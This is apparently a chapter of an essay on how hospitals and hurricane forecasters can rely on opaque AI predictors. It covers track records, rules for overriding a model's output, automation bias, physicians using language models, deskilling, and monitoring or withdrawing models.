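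These numbers are invented, but experts do tend to reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than they do, and more so when they find it opaque. Clinicians may also want different things from a model. In one cited study, some pathologists wanted the highest possible accuracy, while others only wanted the software to point out suspicious areas for them to examine and didn't need it to be very accurate.

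The argument depends on how people behave, so it could fail in a particular hospital. Doctors might also follow a readable model's wrong alarms more often. In the melanoma study, explanations increased clinicians' trust without significantly improving their accuracy, and a readable model could have the same effect. Clinicians' preferences can also change after they have used a model for a while.

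In 2023, Hatherley and colleagues could point to a lack of evidence that even the most accurate medical AI had benefited patients. The Taiwanese trial has since provided such evidence. Fewer patients died when doctors received an opaque network's warnings, so the doctors evidently acted on enough of them to make a difference. The trial didn't test a readable model alongside the network, so it can't show which would have saved more people, but it does show that an opaque model can help. A trial that measures patients' outcomes captures both the model's accuracy and the doctors' response to it, so it is a better answer to Hatherley and colleagues than a higher AUC.

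### Reasons owed to patients

Some authors hold that doctors owe patients reasons even if the model is right. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that doctors will have at least a provisional duty to follow AI systems if the systems come to outperform them. Holm uses their example of a woman with breast cancer to show the difficulty this creates. A system recommends removing both her breasts and lists the side effects. When she asks why this is better than a smaller operation, her doctor can say only that the system is usually right.

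Holm concludes that decisions doctors and patients are supposed to make together require an explanation as well as a validated model. He allows that a track record may be enough for other decisions.

Durán and Jongsma answer that the woman's problem is a lack of choice rather than opacity. The system could rank several treatments and give the risks of each, and the doctor could explain what each would mean for her without explaining the algorithm. This helps, but a ranking already contains judgements about what matters. Véliz and colleagues point out that a recommendation may depend on assumptions about how much pain is tolerable or how much a longer life is worth, which neither doctor nor patient can see in a black box.

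A hospital can avoid much of this by using the model for predictions instead of recommendations. If the model estimates a ten-year survival of 92% after removing both breasts and 91% after the smaller operation, with a margin of error for each, the woman can decide for herself whether the difference justifies the larger operation. She still doesn't know why the model gives 92%, but she can ask how accurate such estimates have been for women like her. That has to be checked against data that can support a comparison of treatments, preferably from a trial, because the women who had each operation in the past probably differed in other ways.

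*Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that clinicians who can't test an output against their own knowledge will often be unable to answer basic questions about why a patient has received a diagnosis or recommendation. That is true, and some patients will mind it a great deal, though others may not. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

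People who want an explanation may want different things. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, note that an explanation can be anything from highlighted text to a table of values, depending on the data and the use. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) finds no explicit agreement on the foundations of explanation in medical AI and recommends designs that put causal reasoning first. Few current models could meet that standard. Even the readable pneumonia model shows only that asthma is associated with a lower risk of death, and a doctor has to explain why.

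### Conditions for relying on a record

Relying on a track record means arguing from past cases to the next one. The argument is strong if there were many past cases, their outcomes were known soon after the predictions, and the predictions didn't affect those outcomes. The next case also has to resemble the earlier ones. Even then, there is some error rate that the record can't rule out, so the model's users must be able to tolerate errors at that rate.

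| | Hurricane track | Tornado warning | Sepsis alert | Ten-year cancer risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the outcome is known | Within five days | Within hours or days | Usually within days | After ten years |
| Number of cases | Many forecasts but few storms | Many nationally, few in one county | Hundreds or more a year in a large hospital | Many patients, one outcome each |
| Does the prediction change the outcome? | No | No, but it can affect the records | Yes, through treatment | Yes, through screening and prevention |
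| Do new cases resemble old ones? | Usually, except for extreme or unusual storms | Less so for rare storm types and new regions | Often not at another hospital | Doubtful after ten years of medical change |
| Can users absorb an error? | Often, if a later forecast corrects it in time | A false alarm, but hardly a miss | A false alarm, and a miss if staff are watching | Partly, if later tests find the cancer |

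Hurricane track forecasts come closest to meeting all the conditions. Forecasters learn within days how far off they were, and their forecasts don't affect the storm's path. If a three-day forecast is wrong, they can correct it in the dozen forecasts that follow before landfall, though an error that persists into the last day leaves little time to evacuate. The National Hurricane Center can reasonably give DeepMind's model a lot of weight when forecasting tracks without knowing how it works, while being more careful with storms that turn abruptly.

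Tornado warnings are a harder case, although the outcome is known sooner. A tornado that crosses empty fields at night may leave no report, and people are more likely to look for damage where there was a warning. The record can therefore miss some of the model's failures and count some correct warnings as false alarms. A missed tornado may also leave people with only minutes to take shelter, and no later forecast can make up for that. A good record in Oklahoma doesn't show how well the model will do in a region with different terrain and different typical storms.

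A hospital can collect sepsis cases quickly, and a silent test keeps the alarm from influencing the outcomes, though the doctors' ordinary care still affects them. The hospital can then rely on the record for its own patients, provided it measures how much the alarm adds to what doctors already know. It can tolerate false alarms if they are few enough that nurses keep responding, and missed cases only if staff keep looking for sepsis themselves.

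A prediction of ten-year cancer risk fails most of the conditions. A model that a hospital introduces in 2026 won't have a complete record until 2036. Its developer can test it sooner by running it on people's records from 2016 and checking who has developed cancer since, but the patients, scanners and treatments will be those of 2016, not current ones. Checking new patients after two years keeps the cases recent but tests only a two-year prediction. The model may do well on that by finding tumours that already exist, yet be poor at predicting those that develop later.

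A readable formula or a known biological cause would add much more to a model that predicts a patient's ten-year risk than to one that predicts hurricane tracks. If a risk score depends on smoking and an inherited mutation, other research gives a doctor reason to expect those factors to keep raising risk. A score based on an unexplained pattern in an X-ray has no such support until the ten-year outcomes are known.

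### What a perfect season would show

When outcomes are known quickly, the events that matter most may still be too rare to establish a track record. The 2025 Atlantic season had 23 episodes of rapid intensification. Even if a model had predicted all of them, 23 successes would be too few to show that it almost never misses.

Let *p* be the model's true miss rate. If the episodes are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* episodes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time:

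(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 23 episodes, it gives an upper bound of 13% on the miss rate, and the exact formula gives 12%. A model that misses about one episode in eight would still catch every episode in one season out of twenty. If the model had missed a single episode, its observed miss rate would be 4%, but the upper bound would be about 19%.

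To bring the bound down to 1%, the model would need 299 independent episodes without a miss. At 23 a year, that would take 13 years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. Michigan Medicine had 2,552 stays with sepsis in less than a year, so a hospital of that size has 299 such stays in about six weeks.

Real episodes provide less evidence than this calculation suggests, because they cluster in a few storms. A storm over warm water with little wind shear may intensify rapidly several times. If the model correctly predicts intensification from those conditions at noon, it will probably do so again at six in the evening, so the second success partly repeats the first. Episodes can also overlap, depending on how forecasters count them. If a storm's wind rises by 8 knots every six hours for 36 hours, the 24-hour periods starting at hours 0, 6 and 12 all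 qualify as rapid intensification.

Statisticians allow for this by estimating how many independent events would carry the same information:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the average number of episodes per storm, and *r* is the correlation between the model's results within one storm. The value of *r* ranges from 0, if the results are unrelated, to 1, if the model always gets a storm's episodes all right or all wrong. If five storms produced the 23 episodes, for example, *m* is 4.6.

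| Correlation within a storm | Effective number of episodes | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 12% |
| 0.5 | about 8 | about 31% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

The correlation isn't known in advance, and five storms are too few to estimate it well, so a careful forecaster would treat even a perfect season as compatible with a miss rate well above 12%.

A record without misses also doesn't measure false alarms. A model that predicted rapid intensification every day for every storm would never miss an episode, but it would be useless. The supervisor has to count how often the model predicted rapid intensification that didn't happen and calculate a separate range for that error.

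Including other seasons and oceans would add cases to the track record, but this helps only if the model behaves similarly there. The experiments with FourCastNet give some support for this, since what the network learned about strong storms in one ocean partly carried over to another. But the network failed when its training data had no strong storms, which is a warning that success on many moderate cases doesn't show that a model can predict an extreme one.

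Forecasters can supplement a short track record with what they know about hurricanes. If a model predicts rapid intensification over cool water and in strong wind shear, they have reason to doubt the forecast even if the model has never been wrong. They can do this without an explanation of the network, because they can use a theory of storms to judge which predictions would be surprising. A forecast that fits the theory deserves more confidence than 23 past successes alone could justify.

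## Dividing the decision between the person and the predictor

A forecaster who doubts a prediction of rapid intensification because the sea is cool still has to decide whether to change the forecast. Hospitals and weather agencies usually decide in advance who makes such decisions and when that person sees the model's output. These arrangements affect how many of the model's errors people correct and how many new ones they introduce.

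### Five arrangements

Usually, the person sees the predictor's output before deciding. A doctor sees a sepsis alert, looks at the patient and chooses whether to treat. This takes little extra time, and the doctor may have information the model lacks. But a doctor who has seen the alert may look mainly for evidence that supports it.

A hospital can avoid this by having the doctor record a judgement before seeing the predictor's output. The judgement is then independent of the output, so a disagreement between them is a useful warning. The hospital also learns how well its doctors perform unaided. But this takes longer, and a doctor who has committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to drop it.

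When there are many cases and most are easy, the model can sort them and leave the hard ones to people, much as the software in the MASAI trial selected mammograms for a second radiologist to read. This saves the most labour, but it depends on the model being right when it is confident, because people look less closely, or not at all, at the cases it clears.

Weather agencies blend several models and let a forecaster adjust the result. Blending cancels some of the individual models' errors, and the forecaster can add recent observations and keep the forecast steady. Cangialosi and colleagues report that official forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks four and five days ahead, from 2023 to 2025, were about as accurate as TVCA, a consensus of several models, but changed less from one forecast to the next.

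The model can also act alone. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's office, without an eye specialist reading them. In the trial behind that decision, which enrolled 900 people, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. A specialist might do better, but many people with diabetes miss their eye examinations, so the alternative is often no examination. Many phone apps also publish hourly forecasts that no forecaster has reviewed, which is reasonable when errors do little harm.

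### When overriding a yes-or-no prediction helps

Suppose a model answers yes or no, and a clinician can reverse its answer. Reversing a wrong answer adds one correct case, and reversing a right answer removes one. If the model is right in *R* cases and the clinician overrides *k* of its answers, *w* of which were wrong, then:

correct cases afterwards = *R* + *w* − (*k* − *w*) = *R* + 2*w* − *k*

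This exceeds *R* only if *w* is more than half of *k*, so overriding helps only if the model is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

For example, a model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. A clinician overrides 60 of its answers, of which 24 were errors and 36 were correct:

950 + 24 − 36 = 938

The clinician is good at spotting the model's errors. The model is wrong in 5% of all cases but in 24 of the 60 the clinician picked, or 40%, whereas 60 cases picked at random would contain about three errors. But the model is right in the other 36, so the clinician's overrides leave 12 more patients with a wrong answer than if the clinician had never intervened.

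The clinician's suspicions would be more useful as a reason to order a second test. If that test gave the right answer in all 60 cases, it would correct the 24 errors and leave the 36 correct answers unchanged, so 974 cases would end up right.

The rule treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. If they aren't, the clinician should override an all-clear when the probability that it is wrong exceeds:

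cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 10%. If all 60 overridden answers had been all-clears, the clinician would have found 24 sick patients and raised 36 false alarms, which is a worthwhile trade at that ratio. To cancel an alarm, however, the clinician would need to be more than 90% sure that it was false.

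People are most likely to meet the standard when they know something decisive that the model never received. In Paul Meehl's example, a formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema, and someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. On a ward, a nurse may know that a patient's heart is racing because he has just climbed the stairs. A vague feeling that the patient looks better than the score suggests is a weaker reason to override the model, because its inputs may already include whatever prompted that feeling.

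A hospital can find out whether overriding the predictor helps by counting how many overrides were right, but it needs many overrides to do so. If 24 of 60 overrides were wrong, the long-run error rate could plausibly be from 29% to 53%, so the hospital couldn't yet rule out that the clinician's overrides are wrong as often as they are right.

Adjusting a model's forecast is less risky when the forecast is a quantity, because the forecaster can change it by a small amount. An adjustment in the right direction reduces the error if it is less than twice the size of that error. For example, if a model predicts winds of 100 knots and the storm reaches 120, any increase of less than 40 knots improves the forecast. A forecaster who suspects the model is wrong can therefore improve the forecast with a small adjustment, even when the suspicion is too weak to justify rejecting the model outright.

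### Hurricane Melissa

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center made a series of such adjustments in October 2025, when Melissa was drifting slowly south of Jamaica. On 23 October it was a lopsided tropical storm with winds of 40 knots. *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025) records that DeepMind's average track had jumped from the north-east side of the range of models to the south-west side. Both versions of HAFS, the physics-based hurricane model, had moved the other way. The forecaster, Philippe Papin, adopted neither track but moved the official one slightly south, using a blend of DeepMind's forecast and the HCCA consensus.

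All 50 members of DeepMind's ensemble predicted that Melissa would become a major hurricane (Category 3 or higher). Papin forecast a peak of 125 knots, which is Category 4. He noted that some physics-based regional models predicted an even stronger storm, so the forecast of rapid intensification didn't rest on the AI model alone.

As the wind shear over Melissa weakened from 25 to 15 knots, the National Hurricane Center raised the forecast peak to 135 knots and called Category 5 a "distinct possibility". On the morning of 25 October, the models still forecast different tracks. DeepMind's model and ECMWF's AI model had the storm moving west or even west-southwest over the next day or so, while ECMWF's physics-based model and HAFS had it moving towards Jamaica. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025) explains that forecasters gave weight to the AI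 models in the official track because those models had provided the best track guidance that season.

About 40 of DeepMind's 50 ensemble members now reached Category 5. Papin wrote that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty" and kept the peak at 135 knots, just below the Category 5 threshold. His decision was sensible at the time, though it looks too timid in hindsight. A storm that crossed Jamaica's mountains early would have had less time to strengthen. Also, 40 of 50 members amount to an 80% probability only if the ensemble is well calibrated for such storms, which nobody could have checked in the model's first season of use.

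Soon afterwards, the NHC forecast that Melissa, then a Category 1 hurricane, would reach Category 5. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) report in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* that this gave almost three days' notice and was the first time the NHC had predicted Category 5 for a storm that weak. By the afternoon of 26 October, 48 of the 50 members reached the official forecast's peak of 140 knots. One version of HAFS also showed a Category 5 landfall, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 22* (2025).

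Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October with winds of 160 knots, tying the record for the strongest Atlantic landfall. Reinhart, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, reports that DeepMind's track forecasts were as good as the official ones or slightly better. But official intensity forecasts up to four days ahead had smaller errors than those of every model, including DeepMind's, which the forecasters had relied on.

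They did the same for the season's other rapidly strengthening storms. The NHC scores these with the critical success index:

correct forecasts of rapid intensification / (correct forecasts + misses + false alarms)

In the Atlantic in 2025, the official forecast had a higher index than any of the models and caught a larger share of the episodes. DeepMind's model did about as well on this measure as HWRF, an older physics-based hurricane model. The forecasters could see all the models, and probably gained by recognising which ones to rely on for a given storm. But the season had only 23 episodes, so this ranking is less certain than the rankings for average error.

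### Hurricane Isaias

With Isaias, the NHC had to choose between the two kinds of model. The Straits Times reports that a week before the storm formed, DeepMind's model showed that a tropical cyclone might develop. From the first advisory on Tuesday 6 October 2026, it pointed to Florida, while the main physics-based models pointed to Louisiana or Mississippi and generally showed a weaker storm. KSL reports that the NHC stayed close to DeepMind's forecast and predicted a Category 2 hurricane before the storm had a name.

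The NHC's director, Michael Brennan, gave these reasons:

- The AI models had changed less from one run to the next, while the physics-based models had been inconsistent.
- DeepMind's model had done well in 2025 and on the intensity of many Pacific storms in 2026.
- The NHC knew what data the model had trained on, and had helped Google train it on the NHC's own reconstructions of past storms.

The second reason is the strongest, since it is based on dozens of storms. Consistency is weaker evidence because a model can be consistently wrong, and DeepMind's own track had jumped around for both Melissa and Lowell. Dan Brown told the news agency AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs. Knowing the training data helps explain why this model predicts intensity better than earlier AI models did, but it doesn't show whether tonight's forecast is right. None of the three reasons requires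 a forecaster to follow the network's calculation.

Brennan also said that forecasters had become more willing to predict rapid intensification early because physics-based models supported it and because they understood the conditions around the storm. The AI models were one more piece of evidence. Before AI models, the NHC tended to raise its forecasts in steps as a storm strengthened, so they often lagged the storm's actual intensity.

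Isaias peaked at Category 3, with winds of 193 km/h, and weakened to Category 2 before landfall, according to Infobae. At least four people died, and more than 670,000 customers lost power. The physics-based models' track errors were more than twice their five-year average. As with Melissa, the official forecast was more accurate than DeepMind's on intensity. In an NPR report republished by KJZZ, Brennan said forecasters also translate a forecast into the hazards people need to prepare for, such as flooding.

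A plain average would have given Florida a poor forecast here. If half the models predict landfall in Louisiana and half in Florida, the average lies between them, where no model predicts the storm will go. Forecasters then have to favour one group or get more data, much as a clinician might order a second test instead of overruling the first. The models split in a similar way over Tropical Storm Imelda in 2025, and early official forecasts put the storm closer to the south-eastern United States than it came. Reinhart describes how the NHC, for the first time, sent an aircraft around both Imelda and its neighbour Humberto on the same flights to give the models more observations.

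Other NHC specialists remain cautious about what the model can do. James Franklin, the former branch chief, calls it "a more difficult tool to use than the European or the GFS", because it isn't tied to physics and could produce almost any answer. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, also quotes Wallace Hogsett, then the NHC's science and operations officer, who puts more weight on a whole season than on one storm. In the training slides *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*, Cangialosi rates the AI models as good for track and intensity but not for analysing a storm's environment. Forecasters still use global physics-based models and statistical models for that.

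### Radiologists who see the answer first

Forecasters find out within days whether they were right to follow a model, but radiologists often don't. Experiments show that radiologists find it hard to judge when to rely on a model.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it. To measure it, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

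| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| 5 very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the best group misread most cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, far more often than those of any product a hospital should buy, and no patient depended on the readings. But a product that rarely fails gives radiologists even less practice at catching its errors. Clinicians shown biased predictions in Jabbour's experiment made the same kind of mistake, and heat maps barely helped them.

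In another experiment, radiologists instead gave the model too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 180 radiologists estimate the probability of various findings on chest X-rays. The radiologists saw a model's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The model was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The clinical history improved their estimates, but the model's probabilities didn't on average, because those near 0 or 1 helped and intermediate ones made the estimates worse.

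The researchers traced this to two errors. The radiologists gave the model too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent. If a radiologist thinks pneumonia is likely because of a faint shadow, and the model gives a high probability because of the same shadow, the radiologist should become only slightly more confident. A radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent counts the shadow twice and becomes far too confident.

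These results are compatible with Dratsch and colleagues' findings. A radiologist can follow a model too readily when it is wrong and ignore it when it is right. Telling all radiologists to trust the model more would fix only the second error. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, a hospital should usually give a case either to the model or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the model's output. This supports letting the model sort the cases.

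Hospitals can't easily pick out the radiologists who would benefit from AI assistance. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists and found that neither years of experience, specialising in chest images nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted who would improve. In a later experiment on checking facts online, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) again found that people underused AI predictions, and that they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to people. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the cases this way, and showing people the AI's prediction added very little.

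### When a combination beats both partners

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compares how well people alone, AI alone and the two together did each task. The combination usually did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses came from tasks in which people had to choose between options, as they do in making a diagnosis.

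The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combining them gave a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. The override rule suggests that this is because people who are better at a task are probably also better at recognising the AI's mistakes, so they can use its good answers and discard the bad ones. People who are worse at the task tend to discard good answers.

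This result is discouraging for the predictors discussed here, because they matter most where they predict better than the expert. But it is an average over very different experiments, many of which had members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks online. The NHC's intensity forecasts for Melissa and Isaias were better than those of DeepMind's model, and ScreenTrustCAD found slightly more cancers with one radiologist plus AI than with AI alone. In both cases, trained people worked on a task they knew well. The forecasters also had many models to compare and saw the outcome of every forecast.

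To use whichever performs better alone, the clinician or the predictor, a hospital has to measure both on its own patients.

### Physicians with language models

Physicians increasingly ask large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, for a diagnosis or a plan. These models are opaque in the same way as other learned predictors, but their answers are fluent and include reasons, which may make them more persuasive.

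An early trial found that access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with ordinary references scored 74%. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%, so the physicians evidently adopted little of its output.

Later trials found larger benefits. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested 92 physicians on decisions about treatment and further tests, which often have no single right answer. Physicians who used GPT-4 scored 43%, compared with 36% for those who didn't, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it.

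In the preprint *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order in which the clinician and the model give their opinions matters. They built a version of the model that commented on the clinician's reasoning and set out where the two agreed and differed. Seventy clinicians either saw the model's opinion first or gave their own first.

| Arrangement | Diagnostic accuracy |
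|---|---|
| Ordinary references only | 75% |
| Clinician first, then the model | 82% |
| Model first, then the clinician | 85% |

Both arrangements helped, but the difference between them was too small for a trial of this size to show which was better. Asking clinicians to commit to a judgement before they see the prediction may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, and it gives the hospital a record of their unaided judgement.

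These cases mostly came with sound advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of flawed advice in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included checking its output. One group could consult error-free recommendations for six cases. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, so training alone is weak protection against flawed advice. The fall was probably about twice as large in the flawed cases, because the second group's average includes three cases with sound advice.

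All of these trials used written cases, but a study at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi followed 39,849 real visits. Clinicians made their notes and decisions as usual, while a language model checked them in the background and interrupted only when it detected a possible problem. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by physicians who reviewed a sample of the records. The share of patients who said they weren't feeling better was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which supplied the model, took part in the study.

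The Nairobi arrangement has several advantages. The clinician thinks first, the model checks for mistakes, and most visits go ahead without interruption. But clinicians who come to expect a warning may grow less careful, and the study was too short to show whether that happens over years.

### Keeping the ability to check

A person can override a model well only if they can still do the task themselves. The most discussed evidence that people can lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

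*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once they had the tool, they used it on some days and worked without it on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

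| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less attentive when they work without it.

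Critics point out that the study wasn't randomised between the two periods, so anything else that changed could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that tired doctors might find fewer adenomas. Others doubted that experts could lose a skill so quickly after years of practice.

The last row of the table also gives some reason for caution. Trials have usually found that such tools raise the detection rate, but here the rate with AI was lower than the rate without it a few months earlier. Either the doctors had become less attentive even with the tool on, or the patients or the workload had changed. A change in patients or workload would explain part of the fall without any loss of skill. The study is a good reason to measure unaided performance, but it doesn't establish how much AI reduces it.

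A hospital could test whether using the model weakens doctors' own skills by randomly assigning some doctors to start using it months later than others, then comparing how both groups perform on examinations without it. In the meantime, the hospital can schedule regular sessions without AI, and radiologists can practice on old scans with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong. Trainees need this practice most, since those who have always worked with the model may never have developed those skills.

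The National Hurricane Center scores every official forecast, but those forecasts now include DeepMind's, so the scores might not reveal a decline in forecasters' own skill. To measure that skill, forecasters could write down a track and an intensity for some storms before opening the AI guidance. Over a season or two, these blind forecasts would also show whether forecasters still add anything to the guidance.

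### When several AI models agree

Forecasters also check a model by comparing it with others, but this works only if the others make different mistakes. Most AI weather models were trained on ERA5 and so share its flaws, such as storms that are too weak. The three AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested tended to miss the same record-breaking temperatures and winds.

Suppose two models each predict correctly 80% of the time whether a storm will hit Florida or Louisiana, and both places are equally likely beforehand. Both models now say Florida. If their errors are independent, they are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so the probability of Florida is:

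0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%

Now suppose that the second model in effect repeats the first in three-quarters of cases and is independent only in the rest. They are then both right in 76% of cases and both wrong in 16%:

0.76 / (0.76 + 0.16) = 83%

The second model raises the probability from 80% to 83% instead of 94%. The real overlap isn't known and probably differs between track and intensity forecasts, but a forecaster who treats each new AI model as independent evidence will be overconfident.

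Agreement within a single ensemble calls for the same caution. When 48 of the 50 members of DeepMind's ensemble forecast that Melissa would become a Category 5 hurricane, their agreement showed how confident the model was, but a flaw common to its networks would have affected every member. HAFS's forecast of a Category 5 landfall was stronger confirmation because HAFS computes a storm's core from equations.

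Physics-based models also share errors. ECMWF's model and the American GFS both predicted a track too far west for Isaias, so the NHC was right not to decide by counting how many models agreed.

A forecaster who blends a consensus forecast with one of the models it includes can count that model twice without noticing. Some of the National Hurricane Center's consensus forecasts now include DeepMind's model, and the center's forecasters often place the official track near both the HCCA consensus and DeepMind's own track, as they did for the Pacific storm Iselle. If HCCA gave DeepMind's model a weight of 30%, a forecaster who averaged HCCA and DeepMind's track equally would be giving the model 65%. That may be the right weight for a track forecast, given the model's record, but the forecaster should choose it knowingly.

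## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing a predictor in use

A predictor can become less accurate after a hospital starts using it, even if nobody alters it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* attributes this to changes in patients, clinical practice, equipment, coding systems, the prevalence of diseases and the data that other software supplies. For example, a laboratory might switch its blood glucose reports from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, which turns a normal value of 90 into 5. A nurse would notice the new unit, but a model built for the old one would calculate the patient's risk as if their blood contained almost no sugar.

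### What to track and how often

Staff can spot trouble earliest in the model's inputs and alert rate, because they can check both before patient outcomes are known. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* and *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommend similar lists of things to monitor. The intervals and warning signs below are illustrations for a sepsis alarm in a large hospital.

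| Measure | How often | A reason to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including missing values | Daily | A blood test usually missing for 5% of patients is missing for 30% |
| Share of patients flagged | Weekly | The share leaves its usual range |
| Overrides | Monthly | Staff dismiss far more alerts, or far fewer, than before |
| Calibration, sensitivity and positive predictive value | Every three months | A figure falls below the level agreed at launch |
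| The same figures by age, sex, race and ward | Yearly | A gap between groups is wider than chance would explain |

To set the usual range for alerts, the hospital has to know how much the number varies by chance. Suppose the model normally flags 5% of 1,000 patients a week, or 50. The standard deviation of the weekly count is:

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9

A common rule is to investigate any count more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means fewer than 30 alerts or more than 70. Chance alone produces such a count about once in 370 weeks. But a hospital that applied the rule to 20 measures for each of ten models would make 200 checks a week and get a false alarm about every two weeks. Real counts also vary more than this formula allows, because infections are more common in winter.

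An input can change without making the predictions worse, since the model may hardly use it. Staff can look up how much the input matters if the model is readable, but if it is opaque, they can make the same change to that input in stored cases and see how far the scores move.

Override rates are also ambiguous. If staff dismiss more alerts, the alerts may have become less accurate or the staff may be tired of them, and if staff dismiss fewer, they may have stopped checking. Someone has to read a sample of the cases to find out which.

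### Deciding in advance when to switch it off

A hospital should agree on limits for a model's performance before launch, when nobody has a failing project to defend. Some faults justify switching the model off at once. For example, if it has been reading glucose in the wrong unit, its scores can't be trusted and may mislead someone for as long as it stays in use.

When a model gradually loses accuracy, the hospital should review it before removing it, because removal can also harm patients. A sepsis alarm whose sensitivity has dropped from 60% to 45% may still flag some patients whom staff would otherwise treat late. The hospital has to compare the alarm with whatever would replace it, which might be an older version, a simple score based on vital signs, or no alarm.

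*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends preparing a rollback plan before high-risk uses begin. The plan should name someone with the authority to switch the model off at night, and state how staff will hear about the shutdown and what they will do without the model. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that staff may have lost some skill by then. A weather agency is better prepared for a withdrawal because its forecasters already consult several other models every day.

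The first year after approval deserves the closest attention. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices authorised in the United States up to November 2024. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, mostly because of errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. That share may exaggerate how early faults appear, because recently authorised devices could not yet have had a late recall.

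Hospitals can't count on national reporting systems to detect a slow decline in a predictor's accuracy. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 943 adverse events involving 823 AI devices in the main American database. The review concluded that the database was insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective. It collects reports of individual incidents, and a gradual fall in accuracy across thousands of patients doesn't count as one.

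### A correct prediction that looks wrong

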